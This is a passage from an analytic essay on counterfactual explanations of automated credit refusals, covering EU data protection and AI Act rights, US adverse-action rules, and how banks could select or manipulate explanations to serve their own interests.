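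The duty to explain now falls on the company that has the scoring model, but it may be unable to give a complete counterfactual. SCHUFA can work out how a different record would change someone's score, while the lender knows which score would have been enough. An applicant who wants to know what would have reversed the refusal may need information from both.

### What the explanation must contain

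In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough information about the assessment. The company gave her nothing more, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling was satisfied, so she went to court again.

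The information she did have was suspicious because it suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

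In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The main purpose of this right, the court said, is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). The ruling established a link between the two articles that Wachter and colleagues couldn't find in the text. For decisions covered by Article 22, this largely settles the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles.

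The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, even if the process is complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because most people couldn't follow either.

The judgment also comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. It says the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This permits such an explanation but doesn't require it, and it doesn't mean that any true counterfactual is enough. "How far" suggests an account of how the result depends on the data, which is more than the single nearest counterfactual.

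Suppose the bank in the loan example is in the EU and makes its decision entirely by computer. A letter saying only that the applicant would have been approved at 25 would leave out three of the features the model used, including the false default, so it would probably fail the requirement to show which data were used. A letter with all four counterfactuals would name every feature, and the applicant could spot the mistake. If the model used 200 features, such a letter would not be concise, and the bank would do better to list the kinds of data it used and give counterfactuals for the most important features.

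### Checking the explanation, and trade secrets

Advocate General Richard de la Tour had proposed a stronger right in his advisory opinion to the CJEU on CK's case. He argued that people should learn how the organisation weighted its criteria and receive enough information to verify that the method led to the result. He also suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help people understand a decision. The judges adopted his phrase about a genuine right to an explanation, but their ruling doesn't require that people be able to verify the explanation.

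CK could use her right of access to get the actual credit profile, and the company had to explain why its result contradicted the one it had told her about. But most people have no such contradiction to point to. If a bank tells an applicant that £40,000 would have been enough, the applicant has no clear right to the information needed to check that claim.

A company can't withhold an explanation just by calling it a trade secret. If it believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The ruling therefore bars Austria from applying a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

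Giving an applicant a few counterfactuals should seldom raise this problem, since they reveal little about the model. The procedure is more useful for checking the counterfactuals, because an authority that receives the formula in confidence can test whether the bank told the applicant the truth. The applicant can't do that alone.

### Rights to data, queries and uncertainty

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend evidence for overturning decisions, and they say the GDPR "arguably" already gives people rights to that evidence. The support for this claim varies a good deal from one kind of evidence to another.

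The right to see one's own data is the best supported. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data. This is a firmer basis than the instruction to correct inaccuracies in recital 71, which Freiesleben and colleagues rely on. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment confirms that one purpose of the right is to let people check that their data are correct. The judges applied it to CK's credit profile, which the company had generated, so it should also cover figures that a bank calculates, such as Aisha's wrong debt-to-income ratio. The right applies whether or not a decision was fully automated, so the loan applicant could use it to find the false default even if a bank employee had made the decision.

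A right to query the model is harder to establish. Freiesleben and colleagues read the right to explanation broadly enough to include it, and the judgment's remark about different data gives this reading some support. But the remark describes information that the organisation provides, and the organisation can choose which variations to report. A court could reasonably order a bank to answer one relevant question, such as whether it would have approved the application without the default. Letting applicants test their own inputs would go well beyond what either judgment requires.

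The case for a right to information about uncertainty is the weakest. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to learn whether equally good models would give them different results, and point out that recital 71 requires appropriate statistical procedures and as few errors as possible. That duty concerns how the bank runs its system, and it doesn't imply that the bank must train other models and tell applicants the results. The right to an explanation covers the procedure the bank actually applied, and those models played no part in it. But if the bank's own procedure sends uncertain cases to a member of staff, the applicant has a good argument for learning how uncertain the model's prediction about them was.

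They also want people to be able to submit facts the model never considered, such as a record of on-time rent payments. The right to express a point of view under Article 22(3) supports this well, although the GDPR doesn't specify how much weight the bank must give to such facts.

Their more general argument is that the right to contest is meaningless if people lack the means to use it. The CJEU reasoned similarly when it held that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it effectively. But its ruling did not go as far as the Advocate General's proposal on verification, so people probably can't use this argument to get everything that would help them.

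### Article 86 of the AI Act

Except for access to one's data, most of these rights depend on Article 22, so they may not apply when a person makes the final decision. For example, if a bank employee refuses an application after considering a model's score along with other evidence, Article 22 may not cover the refusal. Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 partly fills this gap. It lets a person demand an explanation if an organisation made a decision about them "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

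Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the organisation that used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers systems used to assess creditworthiness, select job applicants and decide on public benefits, among others. According to the preamble, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, so Article 86 mainly serves understanding and contestation. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it matters most when people and AI systems decide together.

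"Main elements" sounds more like the factors that counted most than the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. A bank that gave only a counterfactual would also leave out how its employee used the score. If people wrote the bank's points system by hand, it probably isn't an AI system under the Act, although the GDPR would still cover it.

It is not entirely clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to amendments in June. The European Commission had proposed them partly to postpone the chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending.

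Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, and the Commission's proposal did not change it. If the adopted amendments also left it unchanged, the right has existed since August 2026. But the postponed chapter sets the rules for which systems count as high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply. Until a court decides this, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

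### The unfinished reform of the GDPR

The amendments to the AI Act came from the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. The part that would change the GDPR is not yet law. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must still negotiate with the European Parliament. On 19 November, a coalition including the French human rights league LDH was still urging legislators not to sacrifice people's rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

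The Commission's proposal would change Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions to a list of circumstances in which fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Banks could then automate refusals with less legal risk. The proposal would keep the right to contest a decision under Article 22(3).

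Another proposed change, which could matter more to people looking for evidence, would let organisations refuse requests for access to data if people abused that right for purposes other than protecting their data. A request to find a false default should be safe, because correcting wrong data is plainly a data protection purpose, but a request for information to use in a discrimination claim might be refused. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers, and a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights, as Turki reports on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026).

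None of this wording is final. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to change. For now, the current Article 22 and both judgments apply.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law entitles people to reasons for a credit refusal, whether a computer or a person made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must respond within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires these to be the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

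The Senate committee that recommended this duty in 1976 expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn where their credit standing was weak and to have a chance to correct the mistake if the lender had acted on wrong information. These aims overlap considerably with the three purposes that Wachter and colleagues proposed four decades later.

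The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender can't use the excuse that its model is too complicated to understand. In 2023 it added that a lender can't tick the closest reason on the regulation's sample form if that isn't the real reason. The Bureau can easily withdraw such guidance, and it cancelled dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, which make no exception for complex models.

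A counterfactual alone would not reliably satisfy this duty. Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender may not leave out any principal reason. In the loan example, the principal reason was either time in the job or the default, depending on the comparison group, while the nearest counterfactual concerned age. A letter with only the sentence "You would have been approved at 25" would therefore omit the reason the law requires. Several counterfactuals could satisfy the duty if the lender chose them to cover the principal reasons, but the lender would then no longer be choosing them by distance.

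A lender can also comply without giving a counterfactual, because the commentary allows reasons as vague as "length of residence". Such reasons do little for the aim of education.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act does more than the statement of reasons to help applicants correct mistakes. If a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, the Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the agency must normally investigate within 30 days. If the false default came from such a report, disputing it with the agency would be the most direct way to get it removed, and the applicant wouldn't need to know how the lender's model worked.

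Neither the notices nor counterfactuals are good at exposing discrimination. A list of reasons such as income and length of residence won't reveal that one of them stands in for race. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race except for mortgages and certain other kinds of lending, so a lender often couldn't compute what it would have decided for an applicant of another race. The committee had the more modest hope that lenders who have to give reasons would be less inclined to discriminate.

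### Recourse without a legal duty

None of these laws requires a decision-maker to show people how to get a better decision next time. The explanation required in *Dun & Bradstreet* may include how different data would have affected the decision, and an applicant can use that as advice. But it concerns the procedure the bank applied in the past. The bank doesn't have to mention changes the applicant could make, or warn them that changing jobs would reset their length of employment. It is also free to replace the model the next day.

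The American duty comes closer, because the Senate committee wanted people to learn from a refusal. But a lender can comply by giving reasons that offer the applicant no way to get approved. If the law required only useful advice, the lender might leave out a principal reason that nobody could act on.

A contractual promise to approve applicants who meet stated terms would protect them better than any of these duties, but no law discussed here requires the bank to make one.

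## Where the three purposes conflict

No law discussed here specifies which counterfactual a bank must give, so the bank has to choose, and the best choice depends on what the applicant wants it for. Freiesleben and König hold that the purposes of explanation are "generally in conflict" and call counterfactuals the ideal example. A counterfactual meant for recourse should leave out age, because people can't change their age to get a loan, but one meant for contestation can include it, because age discrimination might be a good reason to contest the decision. Freiesleben and König doubt that counterfactuals are the right tool at all for understanding the model.

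The full argument has three premises: the counterfactual must be true of something different for each purpose, different features suit each purpose, and the usual search gives the same answer whatever the purpose. If these are right, one counterfactual may happen to serve all three purposes, but nobody can rely on that.

### What the counterfactual has to be true of

A counterfactual that explains a refusal must be true of the model that made the decision, given the data the bank held that day. The explanation holds even if the data were wrong, and later events don't affect it. Someone who wants to contest the refusal also needs a fact from outside the model, such as that an entry is wrong or that the law bars the bank from using a feature. For recourse, the counterfactual must still hold when the person reapplies, by which time other features will have changed and the bank may have a new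 model.

In the loan example, "You would have been approved at £40,000" is true of the refusal, but an applicant who changes jobs to earn that much will be refused again. "You would have been approved at £35,000" is false, because the score would have been 5, one point too low. Yet £35,000 is the right target for someone who will stay in the job another year, since the extra year adds the missing point. The counterfactual about the default is true whether or not the applicant really defaulted, and it explains the refusal equally well in both cases, but it gives an applicant who did default no grounds to contest the decision.

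The purposes also call for different features. To understand a refusal, people need to know what made the difference, whether or not anyone can change it. To contest it, they need features that are inadmissible or wrongly recorded, and to change the next decision, they need features they can act on. Huang and Grote observe that inadmissible features, such as race, gender and age, tend to be hard to change, so the features useful for contestation and recourse tend not to overlap. They conclude that we can't expect a single counterfactual to serve both.

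Some features can be changed even though lenders may not consider them, as is the case with religion under many laws. Suppose a model rejects an applicant but would have approved them if they had left their church. The applicant has strong grounds for complaint, but advising them to leave would be outrageous. When an explanation cites such a feature, the applicant therefore needs to know whether the bank is admitting a fault or recommending a change.

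### Distances in the loan example

Suppose a bank uses the same scoring rule as before and counts a difference of £12,500 in income, two years in the job, ten years of age or one default as one unit of distance each.

| Change that brings approval | Distance | Use as advice | Use as a ground of complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 instead of 23 | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 | None, except to wait | Good, if the law bars this use of age |
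| Income of £40,000 instead of £30,000 | 10,000 ÷ 12,500 = 0.8 | Good, if a raise is possible | None, unless the recorded income is wrong |
| Three years in the job instead of one | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.0 | Fair, for someone who can wait | None, unless the recorded time is wrong |
| No default instead of one | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.0 | None, unless the record is wrong | Good, because the entry is false |

The nearest counterfactual is one in which the applicant is 25. An applicant who needs the money this year can't act on that, but it could support a complaint of age discrimination.

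To give better advice, the bank could follow the usual practice in research on recourse and exclude features that people can't change. That rules out age, and also the default, because nobody can undo a past default. The nearest remaining change is an income of £40,000, which is reasonable advice for someone who can get a raise. But because of this restriction, the applicant doesn't learn about the use of age or the mistaken default, both of which are grounds for complaint, even though the bank has said nothing false and may have meant well.

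Other restrictions have the opposite effect. A search limited to inadmissible features would return age but not the default, while a search for likely recording errors would probably return the default but not age. Neither search would give the applicant a plan.

The bank can't solve this by putting everything into one counterfactual. It could truthfully write, "You would have been approved if you had been 25, earned £40,000 and had no default." That applicant would score 11, five points more than necessary. The sentence includes the grounds for complaint and a possible plan, but it leaves out that any one of the changes would have been enough. Someone who took it as advice would conclude that they had no chance until they were 25.

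### Why the features were treated as independent

These distances assume that each feature can change while the others stay the same. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption was naive, but one of their main reasons for making it was to help find errors. If a clerk types £30,000 instead of £40,000, the applicant's date of birth on file doesn't change, so it makes sense to correct only the mistyped entry when working out what the bank would have decided without the error. They also thought it would be extremely hard for decision-makers to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. In their diabetes example, such a model would have to describe how the number of pregnancies, age and body mass index affect one another.

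The assumption that one feature can change while the others stay fixed fails for recourse, because people's actions often change several features at once. Wachter and colleagues partly accepted this, writing that unexpected dependencies, such as those between a person's career and income, may make counterfactuals less useful as guides to future behaviour. They suggested changing several features together, and noted that counterfactuals could still help people understand which data had influenced a past decision. They were right, but this means the same simplification that helps people understand one decision can make it harder for them to change the next.

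The distance also has two jobs. In a search for errors, a small distance should mean that a mistake is likely. In a search for advice, it should mean that a change is easy. Using the earlier notation, we can write the two distances as

$$d_{\text{error}}(x,x')=-\log p(x\mid x'),\qquad d_{\text{effort}}(x,x')=\min_{A\,:\,F_A(F^{-1}(x))=x'}\mathrm{cost}(A;x)$$

The first distance grows as it becomes less likely that the bank would record $x$ if the truth were $x'$. The second is the least effort that would turn the person's present features into $x'$, and it is infinite if no action leads there. Suppose the bank records a 23-year-old applicant as having one year in the job, and $x'$ is the same record with three years instead. This could easily be the applicant's true record if the bank got their starting date wrong, so the first distance is small. But an applicant who really has one year in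 the job will be 25 by the time they have three, so the second distance is infinite and no single number can represent both.

Errors aren't always independent. If a bank attaches a stranger's file to an applicant's, several entries may be wrong together. A mistyped income also makes the debt-to-income ratio wrong. Changing one entry at a time could then miss a mistake that affected the decision.

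### Accepting a decision or doubting it

An applicant who asks for recourse accepts the decision and trusts the advice, while one who contests the decision assumes that something went wrong. An applicant can consider both recourse and a challenge, but a refusal letter that contains only advice encourages them to accept the decision.

This applicant might spend a year getting a £10,000 raise to make up for someone else's debt. They would then get the loan, but the false default would still be on file and could count against them next time. Huang and Grote point out that recourse leaves it to the person to change, which is misleading when the decision itself was morally wrong. If Kenji gains the extra year of experience, the employer may hire him, but its model will still treat applicants differently because of their race.

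An applicant could also make the opposite mistake and waste months on a hopeless complaint instead of looking for a better-paid job, even though their record is correct and the bank treated them lawfully. Checking a record usually takes much less time than getting a raise, so it makes sense to check first. But an applicant who hears only about income has no particular reason to check their record for a default.

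### When a complaint is also an action

Sometimes one counterfactual serves all three purposes. "You would have been approved without the default" gives this applicant one cause of the refusal and grounds to contest it. The applicant can also act on it by getting a letter from the earlier lender and having the entry removed. The score then rises to 7, and the applicant gets the loan with no increase in income.

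Methods designed for recourse probably wouldn't suggest correcting a default that was recorded by mistake. Most would treat a past default as immutable, which is right for people who really did default. König and colleagues' improvement-focused method wouldn't suggest this either, because correcting a record doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay. A method could therefore report that someone has no recourse when a letter asking for a correction would be enough.

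The bank could avoid this by listing "have a wrong entry corrected" as an action for every feature, but it doesn't know which entries are wrong. It would have to ask the applicant, who can answer only after seeing the record.

The two uses of the correction also lead to different remedies. If the applicant uses it to contest the refusal, they can demand that the bank withdraw the original decision and perhaps offer the loan on the terms available at the time. If they reapply, they get whatever terms the bank now offers. The difference could matter a lot if interest rates have risen.

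### Explanation hacking

When several counterfactuals are true, whoever chooses among them has considerable power. In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that recourse explanations face conceptual pitfalls and can lead to what they call explanation hacking. Huang and Grote describe this as decision-makers picking the counterfactuals that serve their own interests instead of the decision subject's.

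The bank in the loan example could protect itself without lying. If it mentioned age, it might face a discrimination claim, and if it mentioned the default, it might have to admit a mistake. The counterfactuals about income and time in the job carry little risk, and the bank can present them as helpful advice. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals chosen for being easy to act on may conceal that a decision depended largely on a characteristic such as race. People may then wrongly believe they had control over the outcome.

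Advertising revenue could make the problem worse. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform where advertisers would bid to appear next to people's explanations. A rejected job applicant might learn that they would have got an interview if their CV had included the programming language Python, and see a relevant advertisement beside that explanation. Greene and colleagues think this could encourage companies to offer explanations, which few consumer services do. But they also see risks, including the "spam explanation", which includes unnecessary features to make it more valuable to advertisers.

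The platform is based on the third of the 2017 purposes, changing the next decision, and would give companies a reason to favour that purpose over the others. A training company would pay to appear next to "learn Python". A law firm might pay to appear next to "be 25", but the bank would not want to send it customers.

### How much room there is to choose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) examined how much freedom a decision-maker has in choosing an explanation in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging a model, from adversarial ones, where the two sides have opposing interests. In adversarial settings, the side providing the explanation wants one that the other side can't use against it.

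Their experiments suggest that there is plenty of room to choose. Using German credit data with 20 features and a common type of opaque model, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. For a typical person about whom a set of boosted decision trees and a logistic regression agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the trees also worked for the regression. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none. A bank's choice of model can therefore determine whether a one-feature explanation exists.

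These small demonstrations on public data show that an outsider would find it hard to prove that a bank was exploiting this freedom, because every choice has a respectable technical justification. They don't show that banks actually do so. Bordt and colleagues conclude that in adversarial settings such explanations are "either trivial or harmful". They argue that an examiner who can query the model to check the explanations would do better to ignore them and test the model directly.

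That is convincing for a regulator looking for discrimination across thousands of applications, but less convincing for a single applicant who wants to know whether one entry mattered. Bordt and colleagues are right that no counterfactual is the one correct explanation, but each is true or false of the model. The main danger is in how the bank selects which counterfactuals to report, and a fixed rule can limit that. If the law required the bank to report whether changing any inadmissible feature would have reversed the refusal, the bank couldn't talk about income instead.

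Bordt and colleagues treat a loan refusal as adversarial, while Huang and Grote treat recourse as cooperative. Both descriptions fit the same bank, which would be glad to lend to the applicant at a higher income but would rather not receive a complaint. It writes one letter without knowing how the applicant will use it, so a cautious bank will leave out anything that could support a complaint, even if it is also good advice. This applicant will be 25 in less than two years and might wait if they knew that turning 25 would add 2 points to their score. A bank that fears an age discrimination claim has a reason not to tell them, so combining the purposes in one letter can make the advice worse too.

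### Models built to mislead

A decision-maker can also change the model itself. Freiesleben and König note that many papers have shown how to make popular explanation methods, including counterfactuals, give any desired explanation, often with little change to the model's overall behaviour. Bordt and colleagues explain that many methods test the model on cases unlike any in the data, so its owner can change the outputs for those cases without affecting real decisions.

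Suppose the bank in the loan example records incomes in whole pounds and adds an exception to its model that approves anyone whose income ends in .01. No real application meets this condition, so every decision stays the same. But the nearest counterfactual for our applicant is now an income of £30,000.01, which is almost no distance away. This counterfactual is true of the model, but it hides all four real routes to approval. Nobody would believe this explanation, but a subtler exception could produce a believable one.

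A manipulated model can also pass a fairness audit while treating groups unequally. Auditors sometimes compare how large a change different groups need for approval. Someone could design a model so that the usual search finds equally large changes for two groups, but a search from a slightly different starting point finds a much smaller change for one of them.

Freiesleben and König don't conclude that the methods are wrong. A counterfactual correctly describes one aspect of a model, and every simple explanation leaves others out. They recommend using several kinds of evidence because fooling every method at once is much harder. For a single applicant, the best protection is to consider only realistic cases and have someone other than the bank choose some of them.

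### The autonomy paradox

Even an honest bank may not know enough about an applicant's life to choose well, and learning more would invade the applicant's privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an "autonomy paradox", because privacy is itself part of autonomy. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. If lenders used information from social media, people might change or hide their friendships to protect their credit.

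The paradox is worse when the bank also has to give applicants grounds for complaint. An employer would have had to know about Kyle Behm's bipolar disorder to know that the personality test was the feature that mattered most to him. Few people would want to disclose such a diagnosis to an employer that has just rejected them. A loan applicant who explains that they are ill and can't work longer hours may get more suitable advice, but they also give the bank a new reason to doubt that they will repay.

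Barocas and colleagues point out that people often give up privacy without losing autonomy. We tell lawyers our secrets and let them make decisions for us, but a lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's interest. They suggest considering a similar duty for organisations that explain their decisions. This could work well for recourse, where it would stop a bank from recommending whatever change earned it the most. It would be awkward for contestation, because the bank would have to help build the case against itself, much like a lawyer representing both sides of a dispute, which we don't allow.

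### What a longer list gives away

One obvious response to selective explanations is to give people more counterfactuals. The main limits are trade secrets and privacy.

A short list can reveal a simple model completely. Suppose a bank adds up points with weights $w_j$ and an applicant is $s$ points short. For each feature, the bank reports the change $\Delta_j$ that would have been just enough by itself. Then $w_j\Delta_j=s$ for every feature, so $w_j/s=1/\Delta_j$. The applicant can now work out that any combination of changes $a_j$ brings approval if

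$$\sum_j \frac{a_j}{\Delta_j}\ge 1$$

In the loan example, the applicant needs either £10,000 more income or two more years in the job. Half of each change, £5,000 and one year, is also just enough, since $0.5+0.5=1$, which matches the scoring rule. For a linear model with 20 features, knowing the change needed in each feature would reveal the whole decision rule. Features that work in steps, such as being 25 or over, take a little more probing. Each answer reveals much less about a complicated model, but Barocas and colleagues warn that diverse lists and interactive tools may each eventually reveal enough to reconstruct it.

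Wachter and colleagues recommended diverse counterfactuals and also argued that counterfactuals protect trade secrets. They reconciled these claims by assuming "reasonable limitations" on how many counterfactuals a decision-maker must provide. The formula above is very useful to applicants because it lets them plan any mixture of changes, but it also helps them game the model and helps competitors copy it. Huang and Grote add that already privileged people can manipulate their features more easily, so disclosure could increase inequality in the long run.

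Counterfactuals can also expose private information about people other than the applicant. Privacy researchers have shown that counterfactuals can help with membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person's data were used to train a model. Models often fit their training cases more closely than new ones and so tend to place them further from the threshold. An unusually distant counterfactual is therefore a clue that the person was in the training data. For a bank's model, this might reveal only that someone once borrowed money there, but for a model trained on the patients of an addiction clinic, it would reveal that someone had been a patient.

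Some methods limit such leaks, but according to Huang and Grote, these methods also require a limit on the number of queries. Huang and Grote accept that a limit makes it harder for people to find evidence, and they think the right balance depends on what is at stake.

A bank can reduce the conflict by computing many counterfactuals and disclosing few. If no change to the inadmissible features, alone or together, would have reversed the refusal, the bank can say so in one sentence, which reveals very little about the weights. If some change would have, the applicant's interest in knowing is surely stronger than the bank's interest in hiding it. When it advises applicants, the bank can round its figures, for instance by promising approval at £40,000 when £39,612 would be enough. An outside authority would still have to check that the bank ran the tests.

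### Putting understanding first

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that explanations of AI decisions should aim at understanding instead of recourse. An applicant who understands why the bank refused them is better able to object and to plan, and the bank has less excuse for citing whichever fact is convenient.

Huang and Grote object that this isn't enough for contestation, because an account of the main reason for rejecting Kenji could leave out his race. Whether they are right depends on how much the explanation helps him understand. If Kenji understood every cause of the rejection, he would also know about the role of his race. But a complete account of a complicated model would be too long to read, so someone has to choose which causes to include. In the loan example, the main reason could be the default or the time in the job, depending on the comparison group, and only an explanation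 that cites the default would reveal the mistake.

The proposal works much better for simple models. If the bank published its scoring rule and gave the applicant a copy of their record, they could see why they scored 4, notice the false default and the points for age, and work out what score each plan would give them. That is nearly everything they need for all three purposes, although whether age may count would still depend on the law, and their plans would still depend on the bank keeping its rule the same. The purposes therefore conflict largely because someone has to select a few facts from a model that is too complicated, or too secret, to disclose.

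Bordt and colleagues likewise suggest that models people can interpret directly may be the only option if society is unwilling to give decision-makers discretion over explanations. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested them when the parties have opposing interests. A bank that switched to a simple published rule might also lose some accuracy or a trade secret. That loss may be acceptable for decisions as important as mortgage approval, especially if the simple rule predicts almost as well.

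### A varied list, or an answer for each purpose

A varied list of counterfactuals improves the chance that at least one will be useful. With the four counterfactuals in the loan example, the applicant learns everything they need. With a larger model, variety alone guarantees little. Suppose a refusal has 100 counterfactuals, ten of which could support a complaint, and the bank shows four chosen at random. The chance that the applicant sees at least one of the ten is

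$$1-\frac{90\times 89\times 88\times 87}{100\times 99\times 98\times 97}\approx 0.35$$

A bank that wants to avoid complaints can choose a list of counterfactuals that looks varied but serves the applicant worse than a random selection would. Wachter and colleagues suggested considering the person's capabilities, how sensitive and changeable the features are, and any legal duties of disclosure when choosing counterfactuals. These considerations are sensible but favour different counterfactuals. How easily a feature can change matters for advice, while the legal duty may concern a feature that nobody can change.

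People given a mixed list must also work out what each item is for. Upadhyay and colleagues found that people tend to follow the counterfactuals they receive, even when another plan would work faster. A reader who sees "three years in the job" next to "no default" may treat both as advice and give up on the second.

It would be better to give a separate, labelled answer for each purpose, chosen by a rule that the bank can't adjust case by case. This fits Freiesleben and König's point that different goals may require entirely different techniques. Barocas and colleagues also want decision-makers, at the very least, to disclose how they generate their explanations. For the loan applicant, the answers might look like this:

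| Purpose | How the bank selects what to report | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting the decision | The full record, every entry that would have changed the decision, and the result of testing all inadmissible features | "We recorded one default. Without it, we would have approved you. We would also have approved you at 25." |
| Understanding the decision | The features that counted most against the applicant, and the range of values that would have brought approval | "Compared with people who only just passed, the default counted most against you. With the rest of your record unchanged, we would have approved you at any income of £40,000 or more." |
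| Changing the next decision | Actions open to the applicant, with their side effects and an expiry date | "We will approve you if you apply within two years, have no new defaults, and earn £40,000 in your present job or £45,000 in a new one." |

The letter is longer than a single counterfactual but still short enough to read. It reveals more about the model, though far less than the full scoring rule would. The bank still writes the part that could be used against it, so an outside authority would have to be able to check that part. We also don't know whether people would read all three answers or go straight to the advice, because the experiments described earlier gave participants only one kind of explanation at a time.

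For that reason, the record should probably come first. If the applicant spots the false default and the bank removes it, they no longer need the advice.
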